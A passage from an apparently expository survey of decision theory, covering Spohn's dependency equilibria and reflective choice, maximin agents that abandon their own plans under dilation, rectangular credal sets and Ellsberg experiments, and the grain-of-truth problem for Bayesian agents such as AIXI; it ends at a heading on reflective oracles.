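| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
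|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium treats the players' acts as independent. Spohn drops this assumption and starts from a joint probability distribution $p$ over the combinations of acts. It is a dependency equilibrium if every act with positive probability is at least as good as every alternative, when the player judges each act by what she would expect of the other player given that act. For Ann, with payoff $u$, this means that

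$$\sum_k p(b_k\mid a_i)\,u(a_i,b_k)\;\ge\;\sum_k p(b_k\mid a_j)\,u(a_j,b_k)$$

for every act $a_i$ to which $p$ gives a positive probability and every alternative $a_j$. The same must hold for Bob.

Suppose that both cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the mixed outcomes has probability 1/8. If Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 3/4, so she expects 1.5. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 1/4, and she expects $\tfrac14\cdot 3+\tfrac34\cdot 1=1.5$. Neither act is better, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

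It isn't a correlated equilibrium in Aumann's sense. In a correlated equilibrium, a chance device draws a combination of acts, and each player learns only her own part. If Ann's part is to cooperate, she thinks Bob will cooperate with probability 3/4, whether or not she plays her part. Cooperating is then worth 1.5 and defecting is worth $\tfrac34\cdot 3+\tfrac14\cdot 1=2.5$, so she defects. In this game mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium as well as the only Nash equilibrium.

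The example belongs to a family of dependency equilibria in which each player cooperates with some probability $x$ and expects $1+x$ from either act. At $x=0$ both players always defect and get 1, and at $x=1$ both always cooperate and get 2. When $x=1$, Ann never defects, so calculating the probability of Bob's act given that she defects would involve dividing by zero. Spohn handles this by treating the case as a limit of distributions in which every outcome has a positive probability. Under his definition all Nash equilibria are dependency equilibria, but *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a slightly stricter definition for such cases that excludes some of them.

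The differences are smaller in Hawk and Dove. In this game, a player gains by being aggressive towards a peaceful opponent, but both do badly if both are aggressive. With the payoffs Spohn uses, the most both players can get at once is about 4.67 in a Nash equilibrium, 5.25 in a correlated equilibrium and 6 in a dependency equilibrium.

Spohn dismissed dependency equilibria when he first thought of them in 1982, because there would be a causal loop if Ann's and Bob's acts each depended causally on the other. In the reflexive model, the acts instead depend on each other because the decisions behind them have become entangled. In *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, an outline written to obtain research funding, Spohn thinks that decisions are nearly always entangled among people, who reveal their states of mind through speech, gestures and facial expressions. Players remain free to make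 themselves independent of each other, which returns them to a Nash equilibrium.

That explanation fits strangers in separate rooms less well than people who have talked or watched each other. If two strangers make the same decision only because they had a similar upbringing, each decision is evidence about the other but does not influence it. The case resembles that of the smoker's gene, where Spohn tells the agent to disregard the evidence.

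Dependency equilibria also allow many outcomes. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) generalises a result of Spohn's and proves that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium without making any player worse off is a dependency equilibrium. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept or reject the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. Spohn says that a fair division, a merely fairer one and the rejection of a low offer can all be dependency equilibria. This covers much of what people do in experiments but does not predict which outcome will occur. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) notes that in generic games the Nash equilibria are isolated points while the dependency equilibria form a set of high dimension, and it studies a notion that lies between the two.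 For the prisoner's dilemma, Spohn claims only that cooperation is a rational possibility. Dependency equilibria also inspired the equilibrium concept for learning agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which proves that every dependency equilibrium can be restated in the paper's terms if the players have a correlation device.

### Reflective choice

Kennaway argues that there is still no general reflexive decision theory, meaning one that can use information about an agent's own future decisions in making those decisions. He compares the situation to that of set theory after Bertrand Russell pointed out that the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself exactly if it is not. Mathematicians avoided the contradiction by restricting which collections count as sets. Kennaway thinks decision theorists have no comparable principle and will not find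 one by exchanging counterexamples, because each side can always find another case that counts against the other.

Spohn did not claim to have a complete theory in his 2012 paper either. The toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem each need only one decision variable. When there are several, the agent has to plan for later situations in which her beliefs and desires may have changed. Spohn wrote about the right rule for doing this, "I don't know, and I think nobody knows."

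In *Reflective choice*, Spohn (2025) proposes such a rule. The agent's strategy specifies what she will do in each decision situation she may reach, for example by learning something, forgetting something or acquiring new desires. Spohn argues that neither ordinary maximising nor sophisticated choice can deal with all such changes. The agent must also judge how favourable each change would be, and the rule of reflective choice makes her strategy depend on this judgement.

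The idea goes back to Spohn's 1999 paper *Strategic Rationality*, which includes the case of a man who has given up smoking. He refuses the next cigarette because he fears becoming addicted again, not because he would dislike it. The paper also mentions wine tasting, which likewise changes what people like. Suppose the first cigarette or tasting is worth 1 to him, and he knows he would continue afterwards. The habit that follows is worth −5 by his present values and 8 by the values he would then have.

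| | By his present values | By the values he would then have |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 0 |
| Accept and continue | −4 | 9 |

The table is the same for cigarettes and wine. A sophisticated agent predicts that he will continue, judges this by his present values and declines both. If he went by his later values, he would accept both. Many people would refuse the cigarette and accept the wine, but nothing in the table justifies treating the two differently. Spohn's account adds a ranking of the points of view. Addiction would give the man a worse point of view, whereas an educated taste would give him a better one. As Spohn roughly put it in 1999, an agent should guard against changes for the worse, seek changes for the better, and be indifferent to other changes. The man should therefore decline the cigarette and go to the tasting.

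In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn uses the same form of argument against earlier theories. For each of two decision models, he gives two stories that fit the model but make different strategies reasonable. The models must therefore lack information the agent needs.

The ranking supplies this information, but Spohn claims no objective standard for it. A cult member may judge that doubt would leave him with a worse point of view. Under the rough form of the rule, he should then avoid anything that might cause doubt. The rule also does not give Kennaway the principle he asks for, because it covers how an agent should respond to the people it may become, but not which predictions of its present act the agent can consistently take into account.

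For beliefs, the ranking is often less controversial. A person who is certain that a meeting is on Tuesday may expect to forget this and, by next week, think Tuesday and Wednesday equally likely. That gives her no reason to become less certain now. If she instead expects to check the calendar, she should be ready to adopt whatever view she then reaches. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, accordingly pairs Bas van Fraassen's forward-looking principle for learning with a backward-looking one for forgetting, under which an agent who has forgotten something should defer to what she believed before.

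## Worst-case rules that abandon their own plans, 1989 to 2021

An agent that follows the maximin rule may expect to respond to new information in a way that it would now pay to prevent, even if it forgets nothing, keeps the same tastes and learns only true things. The theorem that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989 is about a single choice and does not cover how an agent should update its credal set when it learns something. The obvious method is to condition every distribution in the set on the observation. Although conditioning never overturns a Bayesian agent's plan, it can overturn the plan of an agent whose set has several members.

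### A bet on two coins

Someone tosses a silver coin and then a copper one. The agent knows that each coin is fair, but not whether the two results always match, always differ, or are independent. After seeing how the silver coin lands, she can bet on the copper one. If she accepts, she gets 3 if the copper coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If she declines, she gets 1.

Let $k$ be the probability that the copper coin lands heads when the silver coin has landed heads. The copper coin lands heads half the time overall, so its probability of heads after silver tails must be $1-k$. The agent's credal set contains one distribution for every $k$ from 0 to 1. Her plans have these expected payoffs before the toss:

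| | Coins always match ($k=1$) | No connection ($k=\tfrac12$) | Coins always differ ($k=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept only after silver heads | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Accept only after silver tails | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Always decline | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Always accepting guarantees 1.5, and no other plan does as well, even with random choices. If she accepts with probability $a$ after silver heads and $b$ after silver tails, she expects

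$$1+\tfrac12\big[a(3k-1)+b(2-3k)\big].$$

This expression's values at $k=0$ and $k=1$ average $1+\tfrac14(a+b)$, so the lower one can reach 1.5 only if $a$ and $b$ are both 1.

Now suppose the silver coin lands heads. When she conditions every distribution on this, the copper coin's probability of heads becomes $k$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The lowest expected payoff from accepting is then 0, so she declines and gets 1. If the silver coin lands tails, the probability becomes $1-k$, which has the same range, so she also declines. She can work this out beforehand, so she knows that she will abandon her plan whichever way the silver coin lands.

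Statisticians call this widening of the set "dilation". The pair of coins comes from a 1991 book by Peter Walley. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, uses it to show how an observation can leave an agent knowing less about something else. Before the toss, she was sure that copper heads had a probability of one half, because any bias after silver heads had to balance the opposite bias after silver tails. Once she has seen the silver coin, only one of those biases applies, and she doesn't know its direction.

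Her change of plan depends on how she picks the worst case as well as on dilation. If the silver coin lands heads, she fears that the coins always differ, and if it lands tails, she fears that they always match, but the two fears cannot both be true. Before the toss, she must evaluate her plan under one distribution at a time. If the coins always differ, accepting leaves her 1 worse off than declining after silver heads and 2 better off after silver tails. Once the silver coin has landed heads, she stops counting the gain she would have made after tails.

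A naive agent looks at the silver coin, declines, and ends up with 1. A sophisticated agent foresees this and would pay up to 0.5 to place the bet without looking. The problem disappears if she knows a little more about the coins. If she is sure that $k$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, accepting is worth at least 1.2 after either result, so she keeps to her plan even though her set still widens. If she instead knows that the coins match at least nine times in ten, her best plan is to accept only after silver heads, which guarantees 1.85. She follows it, and being able to look is worth 0.35 to her.

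### An opponent who chooses early or late

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain the reversal by treating the problem as a zero-sum game against a bookie, who picks a distribution from the credal set. A full description of the game must also include when the bookie moves.

In what we can call the early game, the bookie picks a distribution from the set, chance then produces the observation, and the agent acts. In the late game, the agent and the bookie both see the observation before the bookie picks. Grünwald and Halpern prove that each game has a Nash equilibrium. In any equilibrium of the early game, the agent follows a plan that is best by the maximin rule before the observation. In terms of payoffs, if $\delta$ is her plan and $u_\delta$ is what it pays, then for a closed convex set $\mathcal{C}$

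$$\max_\delta\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}_P[u_\delta]=\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}}\max_\delta\mathbb{E}_P[u_\delta].$$

The same equation holds in the late game after each observation $x$, with every member of $\mathcal{C}$ conditioned on $x$. The agent's equilibrium choice in that game is the maximin choice after conditioning.

In the early game with the coins, the bookie can choose $k=\tfrac12$. Accepting is then worth 1.5 after either result, so the agent always accepts. The bookie cannot gain by switching to a different $k$, because when she always accepts he loses 1.5 whichever $k$ he chooses. Any $k$ between one third and two thirds would do equally well. In the late game, the bookie chooses $k$ after seeing the silver coin. He chooses $k=0$ if it shows heads and $k=1$ if it shows tails, so the copper coin always lands tails. The agent declines, and the value of the game is 1.

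Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no real inconsistency if one specifies which game the agent is playing. An agent who plans to accept and then declines has switched from one opponent to another. They also explain how information can hurt her. In the late game the bookie sees the silver coin too and may be able to make better use of it than she can.

They add that most agents do not face a bookie, so for them the question is what the world could do after the observation. It seems clear that whatever links the coins was in place before the silver coin landed, so over many rounds always accepting earns about 1.5 a round and always declining earns 1. A bookie who could choose after the silver coin landed would make the copper coin land tails every time, but the agent knows that the copper coin is fair, so by declining she protects herself against something she has already ruled out.

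She may still find it hard to accept the bet once she has seen heads. If the coins always differ, she is certain to get 0. The guarantee of 1.5 averages over both results of the silver coin, and one of them did not happen. The resolute agent at the pub faced a similar objection at ten o'clock, although the benefit of her plan lay in the past rather than in a case that never arose.

### When to condition and when to ignore

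Always accepting amounts to ignoring the silver coin. Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring an observation is optimal in the early game if each probability the agent allows for the event she is betting on is given by at least one distribution in her set under which the observation is irrelevant. The coins meet this condition because the only probability she allows for copper heads is one half, and the distribution with $k=\tfrac12$ makes the silver coin irrelevant. She can't count on learning anything from it, so her best guarantee is the one she had without looking.

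They show that conditioning is optimal if the set contains every combination of its members' probabilities for the observation with their probabilities for what follows it. The bookie then gains nothing by waiting, because he can choose in advance a distribution that is as bad as possible after each observation. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the silver coin is fair and the copper coin has either two heads or two tails, with no connection between them. The set with these two members lacks some combinations, such as one in which the copper coin always matches the silver one. But the agent's worst cases are the same before and after she looks, so conditioning does not make her abandon her plan.

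Conditioning can also waste evidence. Grünwald and Halpern give an example with two distributions, shown here with one choice of numbers. Under each distribution, the silver coin has a usual result, which occurs nine times in ten. The distributions differ only in whether that result is heads or tails. The copper coin lands heads with probability 0.9 after the usual result and 0.1 after the unusual one. Under both distributions, its overall probability of heads is $0.9\cdot0.9+0.1\cdot0.1=0.82$, so always accepting the bet is worth 2.46. Whatever the silver coin shows is probably the usual result, which makes copper heads likely. Yet an agent who conditions each distribution separately has one that gives copper heads a probability of 0.9 and another that gives it 0.1. She judges the bet by the lower figure, values it at 0.3 and declines. Conditioning updates each distribution but does not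 give less weight to the one that made the observation unlikely.

Sometimes an agent can't reach the best plan either by conditioning on new information or by ignoring it. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that hides a goat and offers her the chance to switch. She does not know how he chooses when both of the other doors hide goats. If she always switches, she wins the car two times in three, however he chooses. Grünwald and Halpern add a cost for switching, small enough that always switching is still the best plan. An agent who ignores the host's action gives each door a probability of one third, so she stays to avoid the cost. An agent who conditions her whole set of probability distributions switches only about half the time.

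Another argument for ignoring the silver coin does not depend on the maximin rule. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about a tenth of the days for which she forecasts a 10 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for her other forecasts. Grünwald and Halpern extend this idea to sets of probabilities. An agent who conditions on the silver coin reports that the probability of copper heads could be anything from 0 to 1. She gives this report on every round, whichever way the silver coin lands, but the copper coin lands heads on half of all rounds, so her report is far too wide. If she ignores the silver coin, she reports one half and is calibrated. When a convex set contains all the combinations described above, conditioning is also calibrated, and no calibrated method gives narrower reports.

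Conditioning also looks better if the agent compares plans differently. Walley counts one plan as at least as good as another only if it does at least as well under every distribution in the set. Before the toss, always accepting beats always declining by 0.5 for every $k$. After silver heads, the difference is $3k-1$, which ranges from −1 to 2, so neither option is at least as good as the other. The agent therefore avoids the reversal, since she never comes to prefer declining, but she no longer has a reason to accept.

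### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, looked for credal sets with which a maximin agent can condition and still keep to its plans. They call such sets rectangular. To test the coins, take the probabilities for the silver coin from one distribution $P_1$ in the set, the probabilities for the copper coin after silver heads from $P_2$, and those after silver tails from $P_3$. The combined distribution is

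$$P(\text{heads},y)=P_1(\text{heads})\,P_2(y\mid\text{heads}),\qquad P(\text{tails},y)=P_1(\text{tails})\,P_3(y\mid\text{tails}),$$

where $y$ is the result of the copper coin. The set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that one can build in this way. The agent's set does not. With $P_2$ from coins that always differ and $P_3$ from coins that always match, the copper coin always lands tails, and no distribution in her set allows that.

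Epstein and Schneider's theorem applies to agents that satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions at every point in time, along with some standard assumptions about discounting and risk. Such an agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it conditions every distribution in it. The agent can then work backwards one step at a time. If $\beta$ is its discount factor and $c_t$ is what it consumes at time $t$, the value of a plan is

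$$V_t=\min_{m}\mathbb{E}_m\big[u(c_t)+\beta V_{t+1}\big],$$

where $m$ ranges over its beliefs about the next step only. The theorem also requires every distribution to give every event a positive probability. For the coins, this rules out the extreme values of $k$, but an agent who leaves out everything below 0.01 and above 0.99 still makes the same choices.

Any set has a smallest rectangular set that contains it. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe enlarging a set in this way as adding experts to a panel until the panel is rectangular. For the coins, the new experts combine one member's opinion about what follows silver heads with another's about what follows silver tails. The two probabilities of copper heads, $k_H$ and $k_T$, can then each take any value from 0 to 1. Always accepting is worth $\tfrac32(k_H+k_T)$,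 which can be as low as 0, so the agent plans to decline and follows her plan.

Her plan and her choice now agree, but to achieve this she has given up her knowledge that the copper coin is fair. Judging by the enlarged set, she would turn down the bet even without seeing the silver coin. Not looking is now a worse option, so she has no reason to pay for it. If her original set was right, she gives up 0.5 by planning to decline.

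Epstein and Schneider point out the same drawback using an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, where the probability of blue can be anywhere from one sixth to one half. A bet on blue or green, with a prize of 1, has a two-thirds chance of winning. A bet on red or green could have a chance as low as one half, so the bettor prefers blue or green. She then learns whether the ball is green. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, red has a conditional probability of at least 0.4 and blue of at least one third, so she would rather have bet on red or green. She can avoid this reversal by enlarging her set of probabilities until it is rectangular, but then the probability of red ranges from 0.2 to about 0.56, although she knows that a third of the balls are red. Betting on blue or green now guarantees a chance of only four ninths, so she prefers red or green from the start.

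Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in such settings, but think it is natural in many others, especially in economics and finance, where people's beliefs often concern the next step. One of their examples is a quantity that moves up or down by one unit in each period. Suppose the probability of a rise lies between 0.4 and 0.6 every time, regardless of what has happened before. The probability of exactly one rise in two periods then also ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. If the probability of a rise were unknown but the same in both periods, that range would be only 0.48 to 0.5, and the set would not be rectangular. A rectangular set suits an environment that may change at every step better than it suits a bent coin whose bias stays the same.

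They also distinguish the laws that an agent considers possible from the set she uses to make decisions, which already reflects her backward reasoning. A defender could therefore say that the agent with the enlarged set still knows that the copper coin is fair. But this knowledge would make no difference to her choices, even when someone offers her a bet on that coin alone.

Rectangularity also depends on what the agent will learn and in what order. If she were going to learn whether the ball in the urn is red, her original set would be rectangular and the enlarged one would not. So her beliefs today must depend on what she will learn tomorrow, even if the urn is the same. Other ways of allowing for unknown probabilities lead to similar restrictions. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, derive a condition like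 rectangularity for a rule that takes a cautious average over the candidate distributions instead of the minimum. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that, under standard assumptions, backward evaluation requires constant absolute ambiguity aversion, which means roughly that the agent does not become more or less cautious about unknown probabilities when every outcome improves by the same amount.

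### What else an agent can give up

An agent that keeps its original set can deal with the reversal in other ways. The table compares them for the coins. The guarantee is the lowest expected payoff under the original set.

| Response | Choice after seeing the silver coin | Guarantee | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan naively | Decline | 1 | It breaks its own plan |
| Plan around the later choice | Decline, unless it can avoid looking | 1.5 minus any fee for not looking | It refuses free information |
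| Let the update depend on the plan | Accept | 1.5 | The same evidence can lead to different beliefs |
| Use a rectangular set | Decline | 1 | It acts as if the copper coin might not be fair |

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) find all of these drawbacks unacceptable. They reject the view that Ellsberg's choices are rational. They call a choice rational if the person would not regret it after someone explained it to her without giving her new information. They think hardly anyone would stand by the consequences of Ellsberg's choices once more than one decision is involved.

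Marciano Siniscalchi recommends planning around the later choice, which applies Strotz's consistent planning to an agent with a credal set. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a statistician who prefers not to look at her data ought to be embarrassed. They do not object to Strotz's consumer, or to a smoker who throws his cigarettes away, because nobody can remove a craving by reasoning about it. A credal set, they say, is only a model the agent made to think about what she doesn't know, and she can change it if it leads her to avoid information.

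In his reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi treats the refusal of free information as a trade-off between the value of the information and the value of commitment. In the coin example, an agent who can leave binding instructions with a friend gets 1.5 whether or not she sees the silver coin, so looking does no harm. The 0.5 she would otherwise pay to avoid looking is the value of the commitment. She is glad to look if the coins match at least nine times in ten, so she does not dislike information as such. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein can still ask why she should need protection from her own reasoning when she has no craving to resist.

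Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff suggested in 2007 that the agent should update in whatever way preserves her plan. By Al-Najjar and Weinstein's account, she drops the distributions that would make her depart from it and conditions the rest. After silver heads, she could drop every $k$ below one third. Accepting is then worth at least 1, so she has no reason to prefer declining. After silver tails, she would drop every $k$ above two thirds. (A more recent kind of update drops nothing, and instead attaches to each distribution an offset for what the plan would have earned in the case that did not occur.)

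How much she drops depends on the bet. If heads paid 2.4 instead of 3, always accepting would still be her best plan, with a guarantee of 1.2, but after silver heads she would have to drop every $k$ below $1/2.4$, or about 0.42. Two people who start with the same credal set and see the same coin could therefore end up with different beliefs because they were offered different prizes.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein press this objection with the example of an urn containing 120 balls. Forty are black, and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Winning pays 10.

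| Bet | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Black | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 6.67 |

Suppose the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow and, if it is not, will choose between black and red. Beforehand, she can pay a fee so that a yellow ball also pays 10. If the fee is 3, her best plan is to pay it and choose red, which guarantees 3.67. If the fee is 4, this plan would guarantee only 2.67, so she does not pay and plans to choose black, which guarantees 3.33. If the ball is not yellow, she knows the same thing about the urn and has the same choice in both cases. Yet if she keeps to her plan, she chooses red when she has paid the fee and black when she has not. Her choice then seems to depend on money she can't get back, and economics students learn early to ignore such sunk costs.

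Supporters of the plan can answer that she chose red because it combined well with yellow, not because of the fee. Together the two colours cover all 80 balls of unknown colour, so their proportions do not matter. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that this advantage is gone once she knows that the ball is not yellow. As with the coins, the disagreement is about whether a benefit in a case that did not arise can still be a reason to act.

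They also call the method circular. An agent updates her beliefs to find out what to do, but here she has to know what she planned to do before she can update. The method may also take far more work in a long problem with many possible observations. A Bayesian agent can wait to see what happens and calculate the best action for that case alone, whereas an agent whose updates depend on her plan must work out the plan first.

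Naive planning has the fewest defenders. Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe an agent who pays a small fee because she intends to choose red, learns that the ball is not yellow, and chooses black after all. This leaves her with a bet on black or yellow that she could have had for free, so she is worse off by the fee whatever the colour of the ball.

They do not accept rectangular sets as a solution either, because a theory of rational choice should tell an agent what to do with whatever information she gets. In their urn example, conditioning causes no trouble if the agent learns whether the ball is black, but it does if she learns whether it is yellow, which is not an unusual thing to learn.

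### Caution about rigged odds

Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer a different explanation of Ellsberg's choices, which they keep in the published version of their critique, *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). People who offer bets often know more than those who take them, and sometimes they can change the odds. Caution is therefore useful in ordinary life, as when a used-car buyer assumes that the seller has a reason to sell. On this account, people make Ellsberg's choices because such caution becomes a habit, which they mistakenly apply in laboratories where nobody can tamper with the urn.

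*Introduction to the special issue of Economics and Philosophy on ambiguity aversion* remarks that theories of ambiguity had multiplied for twenty years while the conceptual questions behind them received too little attention. Among the replies to the critique, Nehring argues that a rational agent who does not know the probabilities should look for robust choices, which perform reasonably well under all the candidate distributions, instead of trying to avoid ambiguity. Because what counts as robust depends on the other options and the rest of the situation, Nehring thinks that such an agent may legitimately violate the usual conditions of consistent choice. If one insists on those conditions anyway, aversion to ambiguity appears as a "semi-rational response".

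Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation, like Grünwald and Halpern's two games, depends on what an opponent could do. Declining is sensible if a dealer can swap the copper coin after seeing the silver one, but it gives away 0.5 if the coins are already in the air. The explanation works less well for someone who has no opponent and does not know how two things are related, such as a doctor who has good figures for a disease but none for how it depends on a symptom. She does not suspect anyone of cheating her, and calling her caution a misplaced habit does not tell her which probability to use.

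### What people do after the news

Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) survey the extensive experimental literature inspired by Ellsberg's urns. To test whether people keep to their plans, an experimenter has to add a piece of news, as the urn with 120 balls illustrates. Suppose a person makes Ellsberg's choices, preferring black to red, but red or yellow to black or yellow. She then hears that the ball is not yellow, so both problems become a choice between black and red. If only the outcomes that are still possible matter to her, a principle economists call consequentialism, she must choose the same colour in both problems. If she is dynamically consistent, she must keep to her original choices, which means black in the first problem and red in the second. Her choices therefore show which principle she follows.

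Adam Dominiak, Peter Duersch and Jean-Philippe Lefort published an experiment of this kind in 2012, using a dynamic version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Their subjects acted in line with consequentialism more often than with dynamic consistency. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues reported a similar result in 2021. They used another variation of the urn and had people choose before and after receiving a signal. Most ambiguity-neutral subjects satisfied both principles, as a Bayesian agent would, while most ambiguity-averse subjects satisfied consequentialism but violated dynamic consistency.

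These ambiguity-averse people behave more like an agent who conditions every distribution than like one who adjusts her beliefs to save her plan. An agent with a rectangular set who knew what news was coming would not fit the pattern either. In the urn with 120 balls, the enlarged set lowers the guarantee of red or yellow from 6.67 to 0, because it allows every ball to be black. She would therefore prefer black or yellow from the start and never make Ellsberg's choices.

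Naive and sophisticated agents make the same choice once they have heard the news, so an observer cannot tell from a reversal whether the person expected it. They differ in what they would have paid beforehand not to hear the news.

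## Bayesian agents that must predict agents like themselves, 1993 to 2025

Conditioning never makes a Bayesian agent abandon its plan, but the agent can learn only what its prior allows for. If the prior gives an opponent's policy zero probability, no evidence can raise it. Game theorists therefore look for priors with a grain of truth, meaning priors that give positive probability, however small, to the environment or opponent the agent actually faces. Such a prior is easy to construct when the opponent is simple, but much harder when the opponent is another Bayesian agent, whose policy depends on what it expects the first agent to do.

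### Learning to predict an opponent

Suppose Ann plays the same game against Bob round after round. She has a list of policies that Bob might be using, and she gives each policy $\nu$ a weight $w(\nu)$. Write $\nu(h)$ for the probability that $\nu$ produces Bob's moves in the history $h$, and let $\mu$ be the policy he actually uses. Ann predicts with the weighted mixture $\xi$, which satisfies

$$\xi(h)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(h)\;\ge\;w(\mu)\,\mu(h).$$

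This inequality limits how often she can be badly wrong. Suppose Bob's policy is deterministic, so $\mu(h)=1$, and Ann gave it a weight of 0.001. Then $\xi(h)$ can never fall below 0.001. Each time she gives his next move a probability of 0.9 or less, $\xi(h)$ shrinks by at least a tenth, and $0.9^{66}$ is below 0.001. So she can do this at most 65 times, even if the game goes on forever.

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used this kind of learning to explain how players could reach a Nash equilibrium without starting in one. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues restate their theorem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). The players repeat one game forever and see each other's actions. Each player knows her own payoffs, has beliefs about the others' policies, and plays a best reply to those beliefs. Her beliefs must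 not rule out anything that the actual policies could produce, and a grain of truth guarantees this. Then, for every $\varepsilon>0$, there is almost surely a round after which the players behave almost exactly as they would in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to another policy. The players need not know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

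The theorem assumes a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every policy on the players' lists cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, then defects from then on. If Ann is nearly sure that Bob will first defect in round 10, and she cares enough about later rounds, her best reply is to cooperate for eight rounds and defect from round 9. That policy is of the same kind, so it is on Bob's list. Whatever weights the players start with, their best replies are on the lists.

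The example stops working if the players add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. After a defection, Ann may now have reason to cooperate again, because Bob would return to cooperation if he were playing tit-for-tat. No policy on the original list cooperates again after a defection, and tit-for-tat does so only if Bob cooperates first. Ann's best reply is now more complicated than any policy on Bob's list.

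Bob could add Ann's new policy to his list, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that this starts a loop. The longer list changes his predictions and therefore his best reply, which may now be missing from Ann's list. If she adds it, her best reply changes too. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best replies of Bayesian agents who use that class to make their predictions.

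### Two impossibility results

For two decades after 1993, game theorists found only small classes of this kind, and some proved that attractive versions of the problem have no solution. Their results are easiest to follow in matching pennies, where Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins 1 if the coins match, and Bob wins 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, each shows heads with probability one half.

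Dean Foster and Peyton Young published their argument in 2001. Let $p$ be the probability that Ann gives to Bob's showing heads, and suppose she cares only about the current round. Heads is then worth $p$ to her and tails $1-p$, so she is willing to randomise only if $p$ is exactly one half. Now add a small random bonus $b$ to her payoff for matching on heads. She is willing to randomise only if

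$$(1+b)\,p=1-p,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p=\frac{1}{2+b}.$$

With $b=0.01$, she would need a $p$ of about 0.4975. But her prior and the history determine $p$, and there are only countably many finite histories, whereas $b$ can take any value in a continuous range. The probability that $p$ ever exactly equals the value she needs is therefore zero. The same holds for Bob, so neither player ever randomises.

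If Ann and Bob learned to predict each other, Ann would be almost certain of Bob's next move and would match it, while Bob would be almost certain of hers and would avoid it. Both would then be almost certain to win the same round, which only one of them can win. So at least one of them never learns to predict the other, and they do not reach the equilibrium.

John Nachbar's results of 1997 and 2005 do not need the random bonus. As Wyeth and colleagues present them, they concern games like matching pennies, and they show that no class of policies can meet four conditions together:

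- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every randomising policy in the class, the class also has a deterministic policy that takes only actions to which the first gives at least some fixed probability.
- Every player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

The problem is roughly that if Ann has a deterministic policy that is nearly a best reply, Bob's class contains the policy that computes her next move and shows the opposite face. If Bob used it, Ann would learn to predict him but still lose every round, so her policy would not be nearly a best reply.

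### AIXI and the class it cannot join

Marcus Hutter proposed the Bayesian agent AIXI in 2000. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), it can interact with any environment that a computer program could simulate, including environments with random elements. AIXI gives an environment $\nu$ a weight of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment with a 20-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a million. AIXI then chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff under this weighted mixture of environments. It does not need to forecast its own later behaviour, because it works out the best action for every future history and assumes that it will take that action. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls AIXI a gold standard for practical programs to aim at.

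AIXI is not itself a program. Suppose a program could learn to predict every sequence of 0s and 1s that any program can generate. A second program could run the first and output whichever digit the first considers less likely. The first program would never learn to predict that sequence, even though a program generates it. So no program can do what AIXI's mixture does, and AIXI is not computable either, as Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) point out in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*.

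Because AIXI is not computable, an environment that contains it is not generally computable either. When two AIXI agents play matching pennies, each one's prior includes every computable opponent but may not include the other agent. AIXI is therefore guaranteed a grain of truth against any ordinary program, but not against a copy of itself.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes AIXI's actions as limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce successive approximations that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have settled. Leike and colleagues cite a later result that optimal policies are not limit-computable in general for a broader class of environments, where programs can only approximate the probabilities from below.

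### Reflective oracles

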